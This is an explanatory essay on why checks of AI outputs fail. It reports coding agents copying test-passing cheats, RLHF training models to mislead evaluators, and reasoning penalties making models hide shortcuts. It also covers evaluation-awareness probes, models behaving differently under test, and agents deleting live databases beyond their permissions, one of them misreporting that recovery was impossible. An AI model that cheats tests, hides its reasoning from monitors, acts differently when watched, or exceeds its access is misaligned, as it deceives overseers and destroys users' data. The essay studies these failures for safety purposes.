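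Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when there were no earlier cheats, 30 of 68 agents cheated after being told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

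Rejecting a cheat gave surprisingly little protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of those 172 agents (34%) cheated. In the acceptance formula, the reviewer's false-acceptance rate was under 1%, but showing rejected cheats to the next agents probably lowered the share of good work among later submissions.

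Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copied the cheats. The first is that an "accepted" label works as permission. Agents often mentioned the label in their written reasoning, and in another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The second is that the cheat showed a method that worked, when every honest attempt had failed. This would explain why agents also copied cheats marked as rejected.

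The timing of warnings also mattered. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of the agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the cheat had been accepted.

The models' parameters never changed during these experiments, so the effect came from what was in the agents' context. It carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This suggests that an operator can remove most of the effect by starting a new context, as janus did when a line of text went wrong. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record also stops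 them from spreading.

In larger networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on these networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An earlier study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Vaid's problems were unusual because no honest program could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The high percentages therefore show how easily cheating can spread but don't measure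 how often it happens in ordinary work.

### Training on the verdicts

When a developer uses a check's verdicts as rewards, the generator itself changes. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among outputs the generator would have produced anyway. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, then repeats the process on the changed model, so the generator can end up much more different from the original.

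That doesn't make training worse for a given score. Gao and colleagues found that true quality looked similar for the two methods at equal scores on the imperfect reward model, and that it peaked somewhat higher with reinforcement learning. But training leaves the errors in the generator. An engineer who chooses an overrated valve has one bad valve, while a generator trained to produce overrated valves will keep producing them.

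A developer can't avoid over-optimisation just by doing without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* also found it in methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and nearly the same formula described it in both cases. Correcting for a preference for long answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

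Human judges are also imperfect checks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgments, usually through a reward model that predicts them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF (2024)* studied this with questions and programming tasks. Training on an imperfect reward taught the model to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when it was wrong. Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone, but it could earn the reward by looking right, as the coding agents did when they overstated their work.

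The researchers then replaced the imperfect reward with a perfect one, which the model got only if its answer was right or its program passed every test. The model became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, evaluators often said they were unsure, because training had rewarded only right answers and the model hadn't learned to explain them.

For an operator, the harm is that the check accepts bad outputs more often. When one output in ten is good, 68% of the outputs that pass the engineer's usual check are good. If training raised the share of bad outputs that pass from 5% to 10% and changed nothing else, the 68% would fall to 51%. The operator might not notice, because more outputs would pass.

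Many operators also read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which can reveal a shortcut that the answer hides. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had reached the model's written thoughts. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

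If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would be 126 for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the original 100 and would have mentioned about 80 of the 126, so unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the training was working, because mentions fell.

In a comparable Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the model's thoughts, its mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the change, although we can't tell from one small run how large the effect would be elsewhere. Even after the change, the reasoning was still of some use, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

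Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating on programming tasks by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained hard, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Vaid also cites later work in which models learned to conceal cheating when training penalised only their final actions.

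Misleading reasoning can appear even when the developer takes precautions. A common precaution in reinforcement learning is to penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that open models trained with this penalty still learned to cheat, while their written reasoning was about solving the problem properly.

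An operator who rejects an output after seeing a shortcut in the model's reasoning can keep using the same check on later outputs. But if a developer trains the model on that rejection, the model may take fewer shortcuts, or it may take just as many and show fewer signs of them in its reasoning. The developer then needs another way to find out which happened.

Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new human judgments during training, and retraining the reward model on them, should reduce over-optimisation because the reward model then learns about the unusual outputs it now has to score. The calculation assumes that the raters are right. New judgments from the same raters won't correct a mistake they all keep making.

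### Training on outputs that passed

Developers also use accepted outputs as training examples for another model. This may not be safe even if every example is harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called *subliminal learning*, in which training examples pass on a trait that nobody can see in them.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact (2026)* describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. The numbers contain no mention of cats, but a "student" model trained on them sometimes comes to share the obsession. It may answer enthusiastically that it loves cats when asked for its favourite animal.

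Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student shared a base model. This may be because two models that start from the same parameters represent things in the same way, so training the student to produce the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher's other traits. An inspector can't prevent this by reading the examples, because no single sequence of numbers contains a fault and the trait is presumably spread across many of them.

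Cloud and colleagues observed subliminal learning in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a Qwen2.5 model, and other researchers later reported it in a Gemma 3 model. Researchers still disagree about how general it is. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the original ones. If that is right, developers might avoid the problem by training differently. But OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how its service trains customers' models, so the researchers mainly studied open models, and the explanation is harder to confirm for the GPT results.

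A careful developer could use a teacher and a student built on different base models, or avoid taking examples from any model with traits the student shouldn't have. An engineer who only reads the outputs and builds valves from them doesn't face this problem, because no model learns from the outputs.

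## What pretrained models know about being tested

A generator can behave well in a trial and badly afterwards only if it distinguishes the two situations. Selecting outputs that pass a check can let through errors the check misses, even if the generator can't tell it is being checked. But the generator can aim errors at a check only if it somehow represents being checked.

An engineer uses trial jobs to estimate the share of good designs and the rate at which bad ones pass. Those estimates apply to real jobs only if the model produces the same kind of designs in both.

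*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. *Evaluation awareness* is the part of that knowledge that distinguishes being tested from ordinary use (deployment). People use the term for at least three things. A model may represent the difference, meaning that its internal calculations differ between tests and ordinary requests. It may state the difference, by writing that a prompt looks like a test. Or it may act on the difference for a purpose, such as giving safer answers in tests to pass them. There is fairly good evidence that base models represent some such difference. They rarely state it, and none has been observed in experiments so far acting on it for a purpose of its own.

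### How predicting text could teach a model about tests

As *Cyborgism* stressed, a base model has only the prompt to go on. But the prompt can contain many clues, and training rewards the model for using them.

Suppose half of the documents that open with a certain sentence about valves are exam papers, in which the next token is "A" 90% of the time. The other half are forum posts, in which the next token is never "A". A model that can't distinguish the two does best by giving "A" a probability of 45%. If the model can detect a question number or a list of marks, it can give "A" 90% in exam papers and almost zero in forum posts. A model therefore predicts better when it can infer where a text comes from.

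To recognise that it is being tested, a model has to do much more than recognise an exam paper. It has to connect the text with facts about language models, such as the fact that developers test them with multiple-choice questions. A base model has probably read such facts. *Exploring Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) Fine-Tuning in LLMs* suggests that models learn to distinguish tests from deployment by making such connections, because their training text may include papers, articles and code about how developers build them.

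In 2023, researchers tested whether models can use facts from training that are not in their prompt, an ability they called *out-of-context reasoning*. They trained GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models further on a description of a test, with no examples of how to answer it. The models could then pass the test, and larger models did better. This worked only when the training text included variations of the description, so a description that appears once or twice in a large collection of text may teach a model much less.

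People who use base models also report striking examples of how much these models infer. One well-known blogger pasted a new comment of their own into GPT-4's base model, added a date and the word "Author", and the model supplied their pseudonym. Another user gave the model a personal essay, and it continued with a list of opinions that included several unusual ones the user held. These are anecdotes, and nobody counted the failures. The blogger had published a great deal under that pseudonym, and the essay's author said that the list also contained opinions they didn't hold and that the model missed their main interest. The anecdotes suggest that a base model can extract a lot from a prompt, but guessing who wrote a text is a different task from noticing a test.

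### Asking models what they know

The best-known measure of situational awareness is the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), from 2024. It has more than 12,000 questions in seven categories, according to Inspect Evals' *SAD*. In one task, the model reads a text and chooses whether it would most likely have seen that text in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, testing or deployment.

Scores have risen a lot since then. On SAD-mini, a multiple-choice subset, TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness* lists 41% for the old base model davinci-002 and 85% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. It also lists three sizes of Llama 2, which averaged 46% both with and without post-training. At least in that early family, whatever situational awareness the models had seems to have come from pretraining.

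A model can have a high total score and still be poor at telling test prompts from deployment prompts. When Inspect Evals tested Claude 3 Opus, the model correctly answered 86% of the questions about language models but only 52% of the questions about telling these prompts apart, where guessing would give 50%.

Bad wording may explain some of that. *Revising Stages-Oversight*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, found that GPT-4o mini often misunderstood the questions. When asked whether developers would be likely to hear about a mistake in its answer, for example, it started to discuss how a system for recording mistakes might work. When asked plainly whether a prompt was for evaluation or deployment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly better than chance, though older models still didn't. A model can therefore fail such a question even if it can distinguish evaluation from deployment, which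 is one reason to look inside the network instead.

### What a linear probe finds in base models

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list in each layer. A *linear probe* checks whether a weighted sum of these numbers separates two kinds of prompt.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an evaluator. For each layer, the researchers recorded the numbers a at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences:

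v = (1/16) × Σ (a(user) − a(evaluator)).

A new prompt's score is how far its numbers lie in the direction v. If a layer had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for the user prompts and (1, 1) for the evaluator prompts, v would be (2, 0). Only the first number would affect the score, and a prompt with a low first number would look like a test.

The probes were tried on 100 real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection and 100 prompts from MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random MASK prompt as more test-like than a random WildChat conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe at the best layer scored above 0.7. Random directions scored about 0.5.

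They repeated this at successive stages of training with Olmo 3, whose developers publish the intermediate versions. The base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, already separated the two kinds of prompt, again with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, strengthened the separation considerably, and later stages changed it little.

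Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe directions, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Directions from post-trained versions of the same model scored at least 0.998 with one another. The base model's direction scored only 0.72 with the post-trained ones for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. So fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model represents a distinction that the base model already made.

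An AUROC just above 0.7 is modest, since the probe would still rank almost three in ten pairs incorrectly, and it is the best result out of many layers. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which means the probe tended to rate test prompts as *more* like conversations with a real user than the real conversations were. If the direction represented a clear concept of being tested, the ranking should not reverse between layers.

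### Whether the probes detect tests or only their format

Benchmark questions are tidier than ordinary requests, and many end in a list of options. A probe might detect this format even if nothing in the model represents that it is being tested.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether a probe for evaluation awareness responds to the format of a prompt, using a post-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. She trained the probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. When another model rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout, not style.

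The probe did much better when its training examples included tests and ordinary requests in both formats. It misclassified only 7.2% of the reformatted requests and identified all of the informal test prompts, while the usual probe had identified none. This suggests that the network may contain information about more than a prompt's format. However, the informal "tests" were opening lines from a collection of dialogues, used as a stand-in for real conversational tests, so the improved probe may have learned to identify that collection.

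The probes of Heidari and colleagues avoid part of this problem. They were built from 16 pairs that matched in style and length and differed only in wording that pointed to a test or to a user, so they can't have learned multiple-choice layout from their training examples. But the prompts used to evaluate them differed in topic, style and length, as the researchers acknowledge. A direction that represents something like "formal set task" would also separate many MASK prompts from WildChat conversations.

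Settling the question for base models would require rewriting ordinary requests to look like tests, and tests to look like ordinary requests, then checking whether a base model's internal signal follows a prompt's appearance or its actual purpose. Devbunova studied only a post-trained model, and Heidari and colleagues didn't rewrite their prompts. For now, the safest reading is that base models represent features that usually accompany tests, as the exam-paper example would lead us to expect. This reading doesn't require a base model to believe it is being tested.

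A model's sensitivity to format can make a trial unreliable even if the model isn't deceiving anyone. If an engineer tests it on neatly numbered textbook problems and then sends it rambling emails from customers, its designs may differ between the two.

### Whether the signal grows with the model

An operator would worry less about a distinction based on layout if it were still based on layout in larger models. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) probed 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. They reported a power law, in which multiplying a model's size by a fixed factor multiplies the strength of the signal by a fixed factor. One could use this law to forecast how well future models would recognise a test.

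The evidence for the forecast is thin. Some of the four model families contributed only a couple of sizes. The researchers left out the Qwen family, which didn't follow the trend, because they suspected that Qwen models had seen test data in training. Prompt formatting also substantially changed the result for one 20-billion-parameter model. All 15 models had been through post-training, so the study can't separate the effect of size on pretraining from its effect on later training.

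Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, probed 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2, and found no such law. In Qwen 2.5, the best AUROC rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily with size, from 0.76 to 0.59. Manek also tested for memorisation of the test questions and found no sign of it, so memorisation probably doesn't explain Qwen's odd results.

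The layer where the signal was strongest did change with size in both families. The signal peaked in the last layers of most of the smaller models and much earlier in the larger ones. In the two largest Qwen models, it peaked in the first few layers. One possible reason is that larger models detect the general character of a prompt almost at once. If so, making a test harder wouldn't hide that it is a test, because the model would have the clue before it had done much work on the problem.

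*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real requests and explain why. Another model then sorted the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons were about formatting or artificial-looking details such as made-up websites. In models with around 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons were that the model remembered a benchmark or had worked out what the prompt was for.

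The reasons a model gives may not be the real ones, so Singh and Chaudhary also measured how much each token influenced the classification in two Phi-3 models. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total influence in the smaller model and 45% in the larger, which fits the idea that larger models use more of the context. Both models were post-trained and were asked directly about tests, so the result doesn't show that a base model would consider the question without being asked.

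Together, the three studies give some reason to expect the format objection to weaken as models grow, but they don't support a forecast for models much larger than 70 billion parameters.

### What models write about being tested

A model that represents a difference need not mention it. Heidari and colleagues gave each version of Olmo 3 the same 1,000 MASK prompts, drew three outputs for each, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the text showed awareness of a test. Of the base models' outputs, 99.5% for the smaller model and 99.1% for the larger showed no sign of it. These are the numbers of outputs, out of 3,000, that did:

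| Version | 7 billion: weak hint | 7 billion: explicit | 32 billion: weak hint | 32 billion: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 107 | 5 | 99 | 2 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 68 | 7 | 111 | 4 |
| Final reasoning version | 91 | 6 | 179 | 4 |

Post-training made remarks about being tested more common, but the whole increase came from weak hints, such as a thought that the user might be checking the model's consistency. Explicit statements were slightly more common in the base models, though the numbers are tiny. A base model also drifts between kinds of text, so some of its explicit statements may belong to a character in the text it was writing.

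These figures depend on the instructions given to the judge, GPT-5.4, which was told to choose the lower category when in doubt. With a looser instruction and a scale from 0 to 100, it scored 9.2% of the smaller base model's outputs above zero, along with 14.9% of the larger one's and well over half of those from the post-trained versions. The researchers read 80 outputs from reasoning models that had scored zero under the strict instruction and high under the loose one. Only four mentioned a test, and the rest mostly discussed the role that the prompt had assigned. The strict figures are therefore probably closer to the truth, although the researchers didn't compare either set of scores with the judgments of human readers.

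The internal signal barely predicted what a model wrote. Across the 1,000 prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's score never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value in any of the six models at any layer, and in four of them it was no stronger than with a random direction. The correlation was similarly weak in the Olmo base models. A strong correlation would have been hard to find, because nearly all outputs scored zero and every prompt came from a test. Still, the result shows that an operator can't treat output that doesn't mention testing as evidence that the model doesn't internally distinguish tests from other prompts.

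When the researchers added the test direction to a model's internal numbers while it was writing, the model wrote about tests more often. This happened to some extent even in the base models. The direction can therefore influence the text, but the researchers built it from prompts that mention evaluators, so adding it may simply make the model bring up that subject.

Another study of Olmo 3, *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026), suggests where the remarks come from. Bharadwaj and Kirk gave successive versions of the 32-billion-parameter model 444 prompts from safety tests. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of its written reasoning mentioned a possible test. The rate jumped with supervised fine-tuning, partly because Olmo 3 was learning to imitate example answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a model that already made such remarks. They appeared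 in 21% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to a large set of safety-related prompts.

Imitation can't explain everything, because the rate also rose during reinforcement learning, by about half on average. OpenAI saw a larger rise while training its model o3. The share of outputs on alignment tests that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. No one had rewarded the model for making these remarks. Thinking about how a task will be graded may help a model score well, which is a reason to expect more of it as developers train models more.

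### Acting on the difference

A model's errors can be aimed at a check only if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. There is good evidence that post-trained models do this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that covert harmful behaviour increases when researchers remove a model's awareness of being tested and decreases when they add it. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite a study in which models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often when their reasoning mentioned a test. Some prompts provoke both suspicion and refusal, so Bharadwaj and Kirk compared different answers to the same prompt. In that comparison, the gap in refusal rates varied widely but seemed to grow during reinforcement learning.

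A model can also keep behaving differently in tests when its reasoning no longer mentions them. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add a certain kind of annotation to their code more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test was left. One model still used the annotations 7 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65 points more often. An operator who rejects outputs with suspicious reasoning and trusts the rest could miss this kind of behaviour. But the researchers trained these models to behave this way, and David Demitri Africa points out that a model rewarded for behaving differently in tests may learn the behaviour without learning to work out what situation it is in.

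For base models, the closest such evidence comes from an experiment in which the operator supplied the purpose. *Revising Stages-Oversight* told models to answer either normally or only with the words "I HATE YOU", depending on whether the prompt came from a test or from a real user. In a comparison version, the instruction depended on a coin flip. Two base models, davinci-002 and Llama 3 8B, followed the instruction significantly more often than the comparison would predict. Both failed at a version that required them to switch languages, and Llama 3 8B did no better than chance when asked directly which kind of prompt it was reading. So a base model can sometimes use the difference between tests and real use, or at least a difference in their format, when the prompt tells it to. The experiment provides no evidence that it would do so without being told.

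*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a little evidence that base models working as agents don't look for ways around a test. Six base models were given real software bugs to fix, and a post-trained model wrote the first few steps of each run. In principle, an agent could have searched the internet for the published fix. The models tried to access the network in 144 of 24,000 runs, and appeared to seek the solution in 17 (0.07%). The best of these models fixed 38% to 39% of the bugs in a single attempt, so they were capable of purposeful work. But Qin and colleagues looked only for this one shortcut, and a model might not take it simply because such searches rarely appear in the kind of text the model is continuing.

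A base model that imitates a dishonest supplier may still produce a valve design that looks best in the places a buyer usually checks. This requires only ordinary knowledge of how suppliers fool buyers, not knowledge that an engineer is testing a language model.

When a base model is used only to write text, it receives nothing but the prompt, which gives an engineer a strong protection against it behaving differently in trials and real jobs. The engineer can draw trial prompts from the same stream of jobs, in the same wording, and choose which designs to examine closely only after the model has written them. The model then cannot identify which designs will be examined, however good it is at recognizing tests.

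## When an output takes effect before anyone can reject it

Forty-nine rejected valve designs do no harm because a drawing changes nothing until someone builds from it. Suppose the engineer instead connects the model to the controls of a running plant and asks it to fix a pressure problem. The model outputs commands, which the software carries out immediately. If a command opens the wrong valve and drains a tank, rejecting the command afterward doesn't undo the damage.

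A model that acts through tools like this is an agent. It writes an action, a program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the prompt for the next action. Resampled texts all start from the same situation, but each of an agent's actions starts from the situation the previous one left. If the first action emptied a tank, a second attempt starts with the tank empty. Loom users can go back to an earlier branch because the software saves every branch, but operators can't restore a chemical plant to an earlier state this way.

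Even very rare mistakes add up. Suppose one in 100,000 accepted actions is an irreversible mistake. At a million actions a day, there would be ten such mistakes a day on average, and a day without one only about once every sixty years. But a programmer whose agent takes 200 actions a day would see one only about every 500 days, and could easily conclude that the agent doesn't make them.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, agents taking a million actions a day would take about 8,000 irreversible ones. Limiting mistakes among those to ten a day would require agents careful enough to get only one in 800 wrong.

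### A deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent more than a week building an app with an agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote the code and ran the commands.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. According to heise's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, the agent also had a file of standing instructions to change nothing without explicit permission and to show him every proposal first. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

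The agent then got empty results from the database and, without asking, ran a command that altered it, deleting the live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his later post reporting that the rollback had worked after all.

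Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent was trying to get rid of the records. It wrote that it had "panicked", but that explanation is just another output and is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. SaaStr described simpler causes. The app's test and live versions shared one database, and the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about recovery. Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports, which resembles the apparent-success-seeking that Greenblatt described. But deleting the database didn't make the work look more successful.

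The freeze was only an instruction in the agent's prompt. An instruction can make an action less likely, but the agent still had the access it needed to take it. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

### How one step prepares the next

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* is Grigorev's first-hand account of a similar accident in February 2026. He was setting up a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a program that creates and deletes rented servers and databases. Terraform relies on a *state file*, a list of everything it manages.

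Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated his existing servers as missing and started creating them again. He stopped it partway and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. It then proposed running `terraform destroy`, saying that removing everything through Terraform would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. That sounded logical to him, so he let the agent run it.

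The command would have removed the duplicates if it had used the newer state file. Because it used the old one, it deleted his live course platform, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Someone who read only the last command would have found nothing wrong with it, because the fault was in an earlier step. Someone checking an agent's actions therefore has to consider the state of the world, while someone checking a valve design can mostly rely on the drawing. The agent probably wasn't trying to destroy the course platform, since it had advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate from it. He had overruled that advice to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

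### Ways to get back the chance to reject

If the system drafts an action instead of taking it, the operator can discard a draft they dislike and ask for another, just as with valve designs. Terraform can list the changes it would make without making them, and some hosting services let users collect changes and review them before any take effect. Grigorev now reviews the agent's plans himself and runs every command himself.

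An operator can also give the agent a test copy of the system, so that a bad action damages only the copy, and transfer only the results they accept. This works only if the agent can't act outside the copy. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes an agent that did so in April 2026 at PocketOS, his company, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It searched through unrelated files, found an access token created for managing web addresses, and used it to delete a storage volume that it guessed was only for testing. The volume held the firms' live reservations, and deleting it took nine seconds.

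Backups let an operator reject an action after it has happened, but here too the ordinary backups disappeared with the data. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the database. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used a different route that deleted data immediately. Railway announced the same delay for that route in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

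Backups also need testing. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't control, and every night a program builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can read the data. In two accidents from late 2026, recovery depended on having a working backup. A law professor got back a year of lecture notes through Dropbox after Claude deleted them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a failed backup that forced the makers of a Swedish television show to recut the whole season from raw footage. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

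Restoring a backup can't unsend an email or make someone forget a password they have read. The operator can only stop actions like these beforehand, so many agents ask for approval before each action.

### How often people approve what an agent asks

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to carry out an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could be reasonable, since most requests are harmless. To test whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

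These testers had no projects at stake, so people guarding their own data might do better. Anthropic also ran the study to support an automatic alternative it sells. Still, the drop over a session fits the idea that people stop reading when they have to approve one command after another. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because plans come up less often and give them more to disagree with. An operator may get more from reading one draft carefully than from approving fifty steps.

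In Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, a second model reviews actions and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Adding the tired testers' reviews would have blocked only six more, bringing the total to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what an agent's user wanted. In those cases, the reviewing model usually detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

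As users gain experience, many approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting can stop an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it would have been little use against the deletion of PocketOS's data, which took nine seconds.

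### Failures that allow no second attempt

All these methods assume that people can still use them after something goes wrong. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers failures after which they might not be able to. He imagines an AI system that could escape human control in some situations if it tried. People who rely on it not to try need to know how it would behave in those situations. But a direct test would give it a real opportunity to escape, and if it succeeded completely, nobody could correct the mistake and try again.

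Developers therefore have to train and test the system in safe situations and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". More tests alone don't solve it. After n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So 300,000 such trials would support a rate below one in 100,000, but only for situations like those in the trials, none of which would include a real chance to escape.

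The problem remains after a system passes its first real test, because a more capable system will meet new dangerous situations. Developers will also have fewer safe situations in which to test it. For example, a system that is very good at hacking may be dangerous to run on most computers.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that success is impossible. People can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them, even if the friend has never had the opportunity, and engineers got the moon landing right on the first attempt that mattered. The system only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Developers can study an AI in many more safe situations than psychologists could arrange for a person, and a first success is some evidence that their methods work.

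### The case for learning from small accidents

The opposing view is that most uses of AI agents can tolerate mistakes, and that people can learn from small accidents before trusting agents with anything larger. In Anthropic's sample, 73% of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard. Lemkin, Grigorev and PocketOS all got their data back, and each accident led to specific fixes. Replit customers can now restore even a live database to an earlier point in time, according to the company's *Data recovery*.

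But Anthropic's figures describe single actions. Replacing a state file is easy to reverse, so it would probably count as harmless in figures like these, although it made Grigorev's next command disastrous. Lessons also spread slowly between companies. Replit announced its separation of test and live databases in July 2025, and nine months later PocketOS's agent went from a test environment to live data on another company's service.

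The share of recoverable mistakes may also fall. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* points out that people currently limit what AI systems can do and check their outputs, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. It predicts that people will run more capable systems autonomously and on a huge scale because that will be so productive. The fact that accidents do little harm today would then be a poor guide to how much they will do later.

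### Where goals matter

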